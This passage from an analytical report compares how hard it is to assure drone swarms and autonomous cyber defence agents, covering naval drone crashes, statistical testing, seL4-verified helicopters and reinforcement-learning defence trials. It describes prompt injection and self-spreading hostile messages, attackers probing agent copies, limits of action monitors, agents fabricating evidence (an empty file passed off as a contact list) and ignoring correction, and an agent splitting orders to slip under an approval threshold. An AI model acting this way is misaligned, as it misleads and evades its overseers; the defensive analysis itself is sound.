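In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another autonomous boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and reported it that August. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water and rescued.

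A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. This fits Dstl's warning that trouble may start where separately designed systems meet. The crash also shows that stopping is not always a safe fallback, because a stalled boat is a hazard if others are still moving around it at speed. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without human command, but these accidents involved only one or two autonomous boats.

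The largest figure for combat use comes from Ukraine. Software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions there since April 2024, according to Fink and Westlake (2026) in *NATO Drones*. That is about 110 missions a day. The software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue a mission, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. An operator checks the information, confirms the target and decides whether to attack.

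Fink and Westlake develop such systems themselves, and their article argues that NATO should adopt them. They do not say how many drones took part in a typical mission, how often the software reassigned a task, or how often it made a mistake. If one mission in a thousand had ended at the wrong target, there would have been about a hundred such errors, and the total number of missions would be the same. The total shows that soldiers find the software useful enough to keep using it under heavy jamming, but not how safe the software is or whether the drones coordinate locally as a swarm would.

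Thales, a French defence company, is at an earlier stage. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that it has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system meant to let drones work together under one operator. The start of trials does not show how reliable the system is.

A Swedish test in January 2026 went further by letting software choose the target, although it involved only one drone. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the test, describes a small BAE Systems drone with software from the Swedish company Scaleout. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People defined and started the mission, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene.

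News reports of the test give different impressions of how independent the drone was. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) stresses the lack of human input and external communications. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. According to InternetUA, the team kept a continuous link to the drone throughout. These accounts are compatible if the drone did not need the link to choose its target but the team kept it open as a precaution. In that case, the test shows that the software can select a target by itself, but not that the drone is safe to fly without the link. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since at 95% confidence it is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%.

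| Case | How people bounded the operation | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy boats | A test off the Californian coast | Reuters identifies officials working on the stalled boat, but nobody with a way to stop the other one |
| Swarmer in Ukraine | Intelligence checks before the mission, and a target that a person confirms | The operator, as long as the radio link works |
| Thales SwarmMaster | Flight trials | A single operator has control |
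| Swedish strike test | A test range and a human-drawn map | A standby pilot with a continuous link |

Valkyrie, the Norwegian programme described earlier, fits the same pattern, with at most three drones per trainee.

### When war removes the boundaries

A light-show company can choose an empty harbour and cancel if the wind rises. It can therefore make a safety case for the show even if its drones are unreliable, provided that the crew measures the wind properly and keeps people far enough away. In military trials, small numbers and human approval similarly reduce the risk from drone errors. A supervisor can notice a mistake by one of three drones, and a standby pilot can prevent an attack on a badly chosen target.

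In war, the enemy influences where and when the drones fly. Civilians may live near the target, and neither side can close the airspace to the other. Commanders want many drones, which makes it harder for one person to follow each of them. Jamming can cut the link an operator uses to approve an attack, so the designer has to choose between a drone that aborts when it loses contact, which the enemy can defeat by jamming, and one that continues without approval.

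A map drawn in advance is one of the few boundaries that can still work when the radio link is jammed. But it limits only where the drone may attack. A civilian car can drive into the area afterwards, and a drone that has lost satellite positioning may misjudge where the edge is. The safety case then depends on the software recognising targets correctly in smoke and snow, and among decoys. This is much harder to show than that nobody was underneath, and it is one of the questions that military weapons reviews have to address.

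Ukraine believes that Russia already carries out some drone attacks without human approval. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone apparently heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), an article on the Norwegian site Tu.no that cites the *New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and several others, and say they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Ukraine has the wreckage as evidence, but it is also a party to the war and has reasons to publicise the claim.

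The case shows that in a city there may be no safe place for a drone to fall. It does not show that a human operator would have done better, because the drone hit a wall on the way to its apparent target and could have done the same if a person had approved the attack.

### What the record leaves out

None of these sources gives an accident rate. FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reports that, after the Orlando accident, Sky Elements said millions of people see its shows each year. To judge the risk, an engineer would need to know how many shows the company flew, how many drones were in each, and how often a drone fell without hurting anyone, rather than the number of spectators. The figures for Ukraine count missions but not failures.

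Military accidents are also harder to count because the people involved often keep them secret. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea all declined to comment on the California crash, and Reuters relied largely on anonymous sources. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the crash as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind, but it may only be the first with a leaked video. Successes can go unmentioned too, as when BAE left the strike out of its press release about the Swedish demonstration.

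The failures that become public are usually dramatic. Journalists and investigators take notice when many drones fall in front of spectators, but a drone that drifts two metres and recovers is recorded only in the company's log. Engineers could learn from these near misses, which are more common than accidents and can reveal the same weakness before anyone gets hurt.

Even a complete record would apply only to the conditions it covered. The Melbourne pilot had flown 32 training or operational shows, some of them at night and over water, with fleets of 10 to 1,050 drones. That experience gave the pilot considerable confidence in the fleet, but it was not a reliable guide to how 500 drones would behave in wind at twice their limit.

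## Arguments that cyber agents are harder to assure, and the replies

The simplest argument that cyber agents are harder to assure than swarms is that they lack the physical limits drones have. Whatever their software did, the Melbourne drones could fly no further than their batteries allowed, and boats kept people out of the harbour below. A program working in a computer network has no battery to limit its reach, and nobody can protect people from it by clearing an area around it. A version of this argument applies to each of the five conditions for assurance.

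Many of these arguments come from research on agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Gradient Institute has published two analyses with support from Australia's industry department. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers agents within one organisation, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that deal with outsiders. Both are mainly about office agents that order stock or process claims. Many of their examples are invented, so they are better evidence of how interacting agents can fail than of how often they do.

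### A bounded operating domain

A drone that flies at 10 metres per second for 20 minutes cannot end up more than 12 kilometres away, even if its software is faulty or somebody has hijacked it. A cyber agent with a valid password can reach a server on another continent in under a second. The network also changes as staff open accounts, install updates and connect new services, so the network an engineer tested may be different a few days later.

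An agent can also enlarge its own domain. Reid and colleagues point out in the 2026 analysis that a running agent may open a new channel, follow a link from a stranger or connect to a new tool, and so gain abilities that nobody considered during design. Other people's agents can join the system too. For example, a company may believe it controls every agent in its customer service system, but a customer can send their own agent to make an enquiry.

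The reply in the same analysis is that the owner can restrict the agent's operating scope by giving it few tools, a narrow task and a written procedure. Software limits can also partly replace the limit that a battery puts on how long a physical machine can run. They include an expiry time, a cap on requests and a cap on how many copies may run at once. A defensive agent limited to isolating ten computers an hour cannot shut down a network of 5,000 in an afternoon. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that customer-facing agents usually worked within strict limits of this kind, and that few organisations deliberately connected their agents to one another.

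This reply works well for a claims-processing agent. It is less useful for an agent that has to chase an intruder through a network, because an agent with a narrow scope could not follow the intruder outside it. Software limits are also settings, which can be wrong, as the geofence in Orlando was. An intruder with the right password can change them by editing a file, which is not true of a physical limit such as battery capacity.

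### Hazards that engineers can list

Conventional risk assessment starts from a full list of what a system will do. Reid and colleagues argue that no such list can exist for an agent with a broad scope, because the agent is meant to find its own way of doing tasks that nobody specified in detail. They report that many agents never get beyond experiments because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot describe.

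Harm in a network can also be harder to notice than physical harm, such as a drone falling on someone. Reid and colleagues cite a test in which language models summarised meetings for several parties and leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Such a leak causes no visible damage, so the person whose information leaked may never find out.

Some of the harm falls on outsiders. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) consider an electricity company whose defence system blocks suspicious traffic. The block may protect the company but disrupt a connected grid in another country before anyone warns its operators.

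It is also unclear what engineers should count to measure security. Reliability engineers estimate how likely a machine is to run for a given time without failing. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* was an early attempt to measure security in a similar way, but it described its approach as tentative and left important questions open. One problem is that an hour in the air tests a drone's motors, but an hour without an attack gives little evidence of security.

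Nobody can list all the hazards of a swarm either. Software has one advantage here because engineers can list an agent's permitted actions exactly, even if they cannot list the consequences. For example, an agent's permissions might allow it only to read three folders and submit one type of form.

Permitted actions can add up to harm. In one of the invented examples, a stock-ordering agent needs approval for any order over $10,000, so it splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. In another, an agent managing a power grid reports that a damaged substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second agent takes this to mean "repaired" and tells the public to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout, though neither agent has exceeded its permissions. As with the coat-carrying robots, the hazard comes from interaction, but in a network the harm is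 often harder to see and measure.

### Failures that are partly independent

Many organisations run several agents on the same language model, so the agents tend to make the same mistakes. In their 2025 analysis, Reid and colleagues call this danger "monoculture collapse". They imagine five fraud-detection agents adapted from one model. Criminals find wording that the model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence that the payments are legitimate.

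Using different models helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. The 2026 analysis cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models in the study were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

An attacker makes shared faults worse. In Melbourne, a shared weakness became dangerous when the wind rose, but an attacker can exploit one without waiting for conditions to change. A message that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool the others, and the attacker can send it to every organisation that uses the same product. The message can also include an instruction for each agent to pass it on, which Reid and colleagues call cascading infection.

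Groups of agents can spread mistakes without any attacker, even when their models differ. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called AI Village were organising an event, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Although the agents came from different companies, as Reid and colleagues note, their shared file system was enough to spread the mistake.

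Shared software faults are a problem for drones as well as cyber agents, as the common-cause calculation for ten robots showed. Identical copies also have advantages. If a thousand agents run the same model with the same settings, tests of one are evidence about all of them, whereas two drones of the same design may have different wear in their motors. A software repair can also reach every copy within minutes. But shared faults are more dangerous in networks, because an attacker can exploit them in many places at once without travelling.

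### Tests that resemble use

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure. Engineers can estimate how reliable it is with the "rule of three", which gave the 72 hours for the cloakroom robots and works for separate runs as well. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 0.1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs is about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller. After 3,000 clean runs, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%, or 3/n, where n is the number of runs. For 99% confidence in the same limit, they would need about 4,600 clean runs.

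The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use. In *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2017) stresses that the limit applies to one mix of inputs and may not hold if the mix changes. A colleague asked whether anyone could know the mix a program would face. Bishop answered that it is possible in highly constrained cases, such as the systems that protect a nuclear plant, because analysts can work out which plant faults would require the system to act and how often. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, by Bishop and Povyakalo, provides a way to recalculate the limit when use differs from the tests.

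An invented example shows how much difference the mix of messages can make. Suppose 2,970 of the 3,000 clean runs used ordinary messages and 30 used messages containing hostile instructions. Hostile messages also make up 1% of everyday use, until an attacker starts targeting the agent.

| Messages the agent receives in use | Highest failure rate consistent with the tests, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
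| 1% hostile, as in the tests | 0.1% |
| 50% hostile | About 5% |
| All hostile | About 10% |
| Only a new message that the attacker has already tried successfully on a copy | Up to 100% |

The agent and its test results are the same in every row. In the second and third rows, the limit rises because only 30 runs provide evidence about hostile messages. In the last row, the tests no longer set any limit because the attacker does not choose messages at random.

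Attackers can also search for rare failures. If one message in a million makes the agent fail, 3,000 random tests have a 99.7% chance of missing the problem. An attacker who tries a million random messages on a copy of the agent has a 63% chance of finding at least one that causes the failure. The attacker can then reuse that message against real targets, where it will almost certainly work each time.

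*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) models such an opponent mathematically, as one that can raise or lower the chance of failure on each task depending on what has happened so far. The paper also describes a partial defence for use after deployment, a monitor that counts failures and compares how likely the record would be at the agreed failure rate and at several higher rates. For example, two failures in the first ten tasks would be nearly 7,000 times as likely at a failure rate of 20% as at 0.1%. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence for a higher rate is strong enough, and engineers can set the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of use.

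This defence works for both robots and software, and it does not require the tasks to be independent. However, it depends on counting failures, so it can shorten a long campaign of small attacks but cannot prevent an attack that destroys a database at the first attempt. It also cannot count a leak that nobody notices.

Another weakness of language-model agents is that they receive both orders and data as text. A web page that an agent reads for information may contain instructions, and the agent may follow them. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that documented 506 attempts to plant such instructions within 72 hours. One remedy is to have a separate agent read and rephrase outside text. That agent has no permission to do anything else, so a hostile instruction that takes it over cannot directly trigger an action.

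Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for the gap between simulation and use by multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for more complex settings. After 3,000 clean runs, the observed rate is zero, so multiplying it has no effect. Engineers would do better to multiply the 0.1% limit. With a factor of ten, they would plan for a failure rate of up to 1%. But no fixed factor is safe against someone who is looking for the worst case. In the example above, the limit rose fiftyfold when half of the messages were hostile, so a factor of ten would be far too low.

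Software is easier to test, which makes up for some of this. If each run takes ten minutes, 3,000 runs take 500 hours on one machine but half an hour on a thousand copies. Engineers can restore the same starting point each time, record every action and repeat a failure until they understand it. A copied network can run the same programs as the original, whereas a drone simulator can only approximate the wind. Engineers can also have their own testers attack the system. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberate attacks and induced faults for finding rare failures, because repeating normal conditions may never reveal them.

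The advantage is greatest when the agent and its surroundings stay the same. A small change to an agent's instructions, or one new tool, can alter its behaviour so much that Reid and colleagues would treat it as a different agent. Earlier runs are then weaker evidence about the new version. Testers can also copy a company's servers much more easily than they can reproduce its customers, its suppliers' systems and potential attackers.

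### A fallback that works in time

Yazdinejad and colleagues base their argument on speed. A power grid under attack may have to isolate a substation within milliseconds to stop the failure from spreading, but the authorisation procedures take minutes or longer. They call this difference the "governance latency gap". The system acts before a person can consider the decision, so human judgement has to go into the design.

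Their grid case is a thought experiment, and they acknowledge limits on how far it applies today. Most systems in use are still tightly constrained, and fully independent defensive agents remain largely conceptual or at an early stage. An automatic defence today might block network traffic, but it would need human permission to operate physical switches or change the settings that protect grid equipment. The need for speed is also not unique to networks, since two drones on a collision course leave no time for people to deliberate.

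The number of decisions can be as much of a problem as their speed. Suppose 100 agents each ask for approval once a minute and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each request. In an eight-hour day, the agents make 48,000 requests and one reviewer can check 960, so checking them all would take 50 reviewers working without breaks. In practice, people begin to approve requests without reading them. Reid and colleagues recommend letting automatic rules handle low-risk actions that staff can undo, slowing the agents when reviewers fall behind, and inserting deliberate errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

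Stopping a cyber agent can cause harm as well. Shutting down a defensive agent leaves its network open to the intruder, and a hospital that disconnects an infected server may lose access to patient records. The shutdown may also be incomplete, because turning off an agent that has started several others can leave them running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues propose that a shutdown order should pass automatically to every agent further down the chain, and that each agent should have a time limit in case the order does not arrive.

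Software has an important advantage here, because a program can hold a command, such as one to delete a file, for a second or a day, and nothing happens until somebody releases it. A drone in flight can't be paused this way because it has momentum. Where the delay is acceptable, holding the command can be a better fallback than any available to a drone in flight. Engineers can also restore a saved copy of a system after a mistake, which they can't do with a crashed drone.

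Holding a command is useful only if the monitor can identify which commands are harmful. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines monitors that learn from labelled examples of forbidden actions and come with a statistical guarantee. With n examples, the lowest failure rate such a monitor can guarantee without blocking everything is about 1/(n + 1), or 1% with 99 examples. The guarantee covers only the kinds of attack that the designers declared in advance, and it can lapse when conditions change.

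The paper also reports tests of language models as judges of whether an action was harmful. On one benchmark, two small models rated a harmful action as more harmful than a harmless one about 80% of the time. Another scored 50% (no better than guessing) to 65%, depending on the wording of its instructions. A monitor that checks a drone's distance from a wall does not have this problem, because it applies a fixed rule to a number.

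Some actions also remain irreversible. A company can restore a deleted file, but it cannot recall confidential data that has reached a competitor. If an agent signs a contract with another organisation, its owner can undo the deal only with that organisation's agreement or through the courts.

### What verified software can enforce

The best evidence for the opposing case comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to test whether mathematical proof could be used to protect vehicles from hackers. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that the original system was immune to cyber-attack. A team of professional hackers, the Red Team, took it over in less than an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues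 in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

The repair relied on seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which program may use which part of the memory and which programs may exchange messages. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers and their colleagues, describes three properties that they proved about a suitably configured system:

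- A program can never gain more authority than the system's access policy allows.
- A program can never change data that the policy does not allow it to change.
- A program can never learn another program's information without permission, except possibly through differences in timing, which the proof does not cover.

The proofs cover all possible behaviour of the kernel, not just a sample of test runs. Engineers had to complete them for only about 10,000 lines of code, and could then run less trustworthy software on top of the kernel.

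Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer in stages. They first ran the old software on top of seL4 in a virtual machine, an isolated software copy of a computer. They then split the software into compartments with limited communication between them, and rewrote the most critical parts in a programming language that rules out many common errors. The camera software stayed unchanged in its own compartment. The engineers expected it to have weaknesses and designed the rest of the system so that a hacker who took over the camera could not reach the flight controls.

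The Red Team had the design documents, the source code, the finished programs, the results of the engineers' analysis and six weeks to break in, but it failed. DARPA then gave it full administrator rights inside the camera compartment, and it could not get out. In February 2017, the engineers repeated the test in flight with people on board. The attacks included rogue camera software designed to change the helicopter's route and an infected USB device designed to spread a virus. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft flew its course safely. Cofer and colleagues report that the Red Team never found an exploitable weakness in the rebuilt parts. Its final report described the vehicles as resilient "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

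This is much stronger evidence than thousands of random runs, because capable opponents were looking for failures with nearly every advantage. However, the proofs cover only the kernel and much of its configuration. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the argument from there to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal, although DARPA writes that mathematics guaranteed the hackers would stay in the camera compartment. The engineers also left radio jamming out of scope, since nobody can stop an enemy from transmitting.

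Another exclusion matters more for cyber agents. Cofer and colleagues assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, and saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker took over that user's identity. Hostile text can create much the same problem for a cyber agent, because the agent keeps its valid permissions while the attacker influences how it uses them. Software can precisely enforce a rule that lets an agent isolate servers but not delete them, but that rule alone cannot determine whether isolating a particular server at three in the morning is a good idea.

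An agent that lacks permission for an action can also ask an agent that has it. The second agent may mistakenly comply, because language models do not generally check whether the requester is authorized. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking permission again before every sensitive action and giving each agent in a chain of delegation less authority than the one before.

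The HACMS method also works best when the arrangement of programs stays fixed. The seL4 researchers expect diminishing returns if the arrangement changes while the system runs, as it does whenever an agent adds a tool or starts another agent. An owner therefore must choose how much of the agent's flexibility to give up for a stronger guarantee.

### Is the contrast overdrawn?

HACMS also supports an objection to the whole comparison, which is that physical machines have cyber problems too. Its methods came from computer security, but it used them to protect aircraft, including a helicopter that hackers could otherwise take over in an hour. Military swarms all run on software, and they face jamming, false signals and stolen equipment. Some may also use language models, like the simulated drones that followed a planted note.

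Swarm engineers have already responded to this. TII recommends borrowing "zero-trust" security, which assumes threats from both inside and outside and checks the identity of every contact. In 2025, Collins Aerospace reported that it had run its software for coordinating several drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on the seL4 kernel. The drones completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware. The kernel controlled everything that went in and out of the virtual machine, which protects the rest of the aircraft's software. It did not improve the drones' decisions, so it does less to protect people from a bad plan.

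The objection is correct about many comparisons, because they pair a swarm in a controlled place with an agent in a hostile network, so both the system and the setting differ. A fairer comparison would keep the setting the same.

| | Controlled setting | Hostile setting |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in physical space | A light show over a closed harbour | Armed drones under jamming |
| Software in a network | An agent that copies details from claim forms but cannot approve payments | An agent that defends a network against an intruder |

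In the controlled setting, the claims agent may well be easier to assure than the drones. Engineers can test it on old forms, limit its permissions exactly and correct its mistakes before anyone receives money. Both systems are hard to assure in the hostile setting, because the enemy chooses many of the inputs, copies of the software share weaknesses, and stopping may help the enemy.

Even in the hostile setting, the possible harm can be harder to estimate for cyber agents than for drones. An enemy who hijacks 20 drones has only those 20, each with limited range and payload. They may be enough to kill many people, but a commander can estimate the area at risk. If an intruder takes over an agent that can copy itself or start other agents, the defender may not know how many agents there are or where they are running. Limits on copying can prevent this if the intruder cannot remove them.

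### Differences of kind and of degree

Three differences between drone swarms and cyber agents seem to be differences in kind rather than degree, but only the first clearly makes cyber agents harder to assure. First, physics limits a drone even after its software has failed, while a cyber agent's limits are themselves software and depend on somebody having protected them. Second, software can be copied, which lets an attack reach a thousand places at once but also lets engineers run a thousand tests at once. Third, software can often hold a command indefinitely or restore an earlier state, whereas a drone in the air has to act.

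The other differences are of degree. Swarms also face hazards that nobody listed, shared faults, opponents who choose the conditions, and too little time for a person to react. Networks usually make these problems worse because more people can attack them, from further away and at lower cost. Language-model agents can also confuse orders with data. This is a sharper difference, but it separates them from simpler controllers, and it applies equally to a drone that takes its tasks from a language model.

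The claim that cyber agents are harder to assure is strongest for an agent with wide permissions, changing tools and a capable opponent trying to mislead it. Engineers can test an agent with a fixed task and few permissions more thoroughly than almost any drone, so the claim is weak for such agents.

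## Tests of autonomous cyber defence agents

Researchers have tested most autonomous cyber defence agents on small simulated networks against attackers that follow a script. They have gone on to test a few agents on networks that run real software, and a Swedish test published in September 2026 compared several of them with human defenders.

Developers train most of these agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. The program learns partly from its mistakes, so training it on a working network would be dangerous, and developers build a simulated network first.

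### How an agent learns to defend a network

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, describe the usual set-up, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists. A "blue" agent defends, a "red" agent attacks, and "green" agents sometimes stand in for ordinary users. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The blue agent receives an observation, such as one bit per computer showing whether the network's sensors have detected a break-in.
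2. It picks an action from a fixed list, for example to scan a computer, block its traffic or restore it from a clean copy.
3. The attacker and any users act, and the simulator works out the new state of the network.
4. The agent receives a reward, a number that is higher when computers are clean and the defence has caused little disruption.
5. The training software adjusts the agent so that actions which led to high totals become more likely.

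The total gives later rewards less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂ and so on, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts 30 seconds, a reward 100 steps ahead, or 50 minutes away, counts for 37% of an immediate one. Damage by an intruder who hides for a month would be more than 86,000 steps away and count for practically nothing. Hicks and colleagues point out that some intruders wait months or years, so a short training run favours short-term wins.

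The sizes of the rewards matter just as much. In one example from Hicks and colleagues, the agent loses 2 points when a computer is compromised, loses 1 for restoring a computer and gains 0.1 for doing nothing. Suppose the 2-point loss applies at every step and a break-in would last ten steps. If the computer is infected, the agent loses 20 points by waiting, while restoring it loses 1.1, including the missed bonus. The agent therefore does better by restoring whenever the chance of infection is above 5.5%. If the penalty for restoring were 10 points, the threshold would be about 50%. A designer who misjudges the harm of disruption therefore gets an agent that is far too quick or far too slow to restore computers. In an extreme case from Lohn and colleagues, an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system achieves it by turning them all off.

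### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

The best-known training environment is CybORG, which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group released in 2021. It can run as a simulation, which represents a computer as a set of variables, or as an emulation, which runs real software. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) describes CybORG's rewards as always zero or less, so the best possible score is zero.

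The CAGE challenges are a series of public competitions based on CybORG. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the organisers released the first in August 2021 and two more in April and September 2022. Researchers have used the second, CAGE 2, most often. Its network has 13 computers. The agent sees 62 values and can choose among 158 actions, which monitor the network, clean computers or set up decoys. The winning entry used only 36 of these actions.

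Lohn and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, which allows up to 361 moves, and with a real network. Even ten computers that each run ten programs with ten security settings give a defender 1,000 possible actions.

CAGE 2 has two possible attackers, each written by hand to follow a playbook. The winning entry contained a separate set of neural networks for each attacker. That was a sensible way to win, but it relies on having two attackers whose behaviour the developers can study in advance.

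Other researchers have found fundamental problems with CAGE 2. Hicks and colleagues report that the developers of Cyberwheel, a newer environment, tried to extend CAGE 2 but built their own instead. Their complaints included a network layout that was hard to change, an inadequate attacker and the lack of an emulated version. CAGE 4, which the Australian defence science group DST dates to February 2024, requires several agents to coordinate the defence of one network.

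### What the 2023 study found

The study by Lohn and colleagues was a joint project of the research centres CETaS, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, and CSET, at Georgetown University in Washington. Its American edition, CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, defines autonomous cyber defence as systems that can protect an organisation without direct human tasking by hardening its computers, managing its network, detecting threats, and responding to and recovering from intrusions. Such systems put together their own "safe, proportionate and effective courses of action". They act only inside the organisation's network, and people still design, test and audit them.

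By that definition, the study found that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. Microsoft's automatic isolation of infected computers would not qualify, because it carries out one prepared action. Lohn and colleagues found that the field was short of large, realistic simulations, data about real networks and attacks, test ranges, and agreed thresholds for deciding when an agent is good enough to act alone. Agents also struggled when the attacker changed tactics or the simulated network changed slightly. It was unclear how to add a computer to an agent's responsibilities, because the structure of its neural network fixed the number of computers it could defend before training began.

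The study forecast that autonomous cyber defence would be achievable only "years into the future". A year later, *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) examined what still prevented organisations from adopting such agents. Researchers have since made progress on two of the gaps: the lack of an independent test process and the lack of agents that can cope with a changing list of computers.

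### Britain's defence programme

Dstl, the British defence laboratory, funded a programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), which ended in March 2025. *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, by the defence company QinetiQ, describes the programme's two tracks. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash ran the first, which developed the agents, and QinetiQ led the second, which evaluated them. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* reports more than 100 contracts and over £20 million of research in the first track.

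The separation is valuable because developers have an interest in good results and may not notice weaknesses they have designed around. But QinetiQ's track also supplied both the simulator in which the agents trained and the more realistic network in which QinetiQ tested them. If both left out the same feature of real networks, neither the developers nor the evaluators would be likely to notice.

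QinetiQ describes the evaluation as a six-phase process for identifying, estimating and updating the main risks, which repeats as developers improve an agent. In a trial, Frazer-Nash, BMT and Applied Data Science Partners trained agents in a simulator called PrimAITE. QinetiQ evaluated them there and then tested the best one in PalisAIDE, a virtual cyber range (an isolated network for testing and training). Both environments represented a military communications network with two kinds of attacker and a range of users.

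QinetiQ scored the agents by whether users could still achieve four mission objectives, instead of relying on the reward from training. This avoids a circular test, since a trained agent will score well on its own reward even if the reward is badly designed. The evaluation made five comparisons:

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No attack and no defence | How well the network normally serves its users |
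| Attack without defence | How much harm the attacker does |
| Attack with the agent | How much of the network's service the agent recovers |
| Agent without an attack | How much harm the agent does by itself |
| Different scenarios | Whether the agent still works when conditions change |

The fourth comparison is especially useful for a safety case, because it separates harm caused by the defence from harm caused by the attacker.

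The move from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE revealed differences in how the two environments were set up, and QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make the agents more robust. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 account by James Short, who reports that the transfer had some success but took significant engineering effort. Neither description includes scores, so it is hard to tell how much performance the agent lost.

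ARCD also put agents on equipment. According to the newsletter, BMT worked with Dstl to install a group of agents on a stand-in for the Royal Navy system that manages a ship's machinery. Frazer-Nash and Exalens installed a "cyber first aid" agent on a Dstl drone system, and the first field trials showed that it could connect to the system and carry out its responses. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) describes the programme's demonstration on a representative military control system as a world first, but gives no success rate or number of attacks. These trials show that developers can connect an agent to military hardware, but not how often the agent makes the right decision.

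Norwegian researchers had already trained an agent in a simple simulation, tried it in a more realistic one and then installed it on a real unmanned ground vehicle (Madsen, Grov and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*). They concluded that the approach is viable. But a single vehicle is a favourable case, because its computers and connections change much less than an office's.

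### Why an agent may fail outside its simulator

The reality gap for swarms came largely from physical effects such as friction and sensor noise. Hicks and colleagues divide the gap for networks into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from how developers turn the task into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. An agent can therefore fail even on a perfect copy of a network if developers choose the agent's observations or rewards badly.

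A common modelling mistake is to give the agent "magic" observations. A simulator contains a record of exactly which computers the attacker controls, and a developer can easily pass this on to the agent. A real defender has only logs and alerts, some of them wrong or late, and an agent trained on perfect information has had no reason to learn to be cautious.

Many simulators also treat time unrealistically, by making the attacker, users and defender take turns. In a real network they all act at once, and restoring a computer may take many minutes, during which the attacker can move on. Hicks and colleagues recommend that developers avoid turns where possible, or at least check how much the results depend on them.

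Leaving out users may be the most serious flaw in a simulated test. Without them, every unusual event comes from the attacker and blocking a computer inconveniences nobody, so an agent can score well with a policy that would make an office unusable. If the attacker's behaviour is fixed, the agent may learn to recognise a particular sequence of moves instead of the signs of an intrusion.

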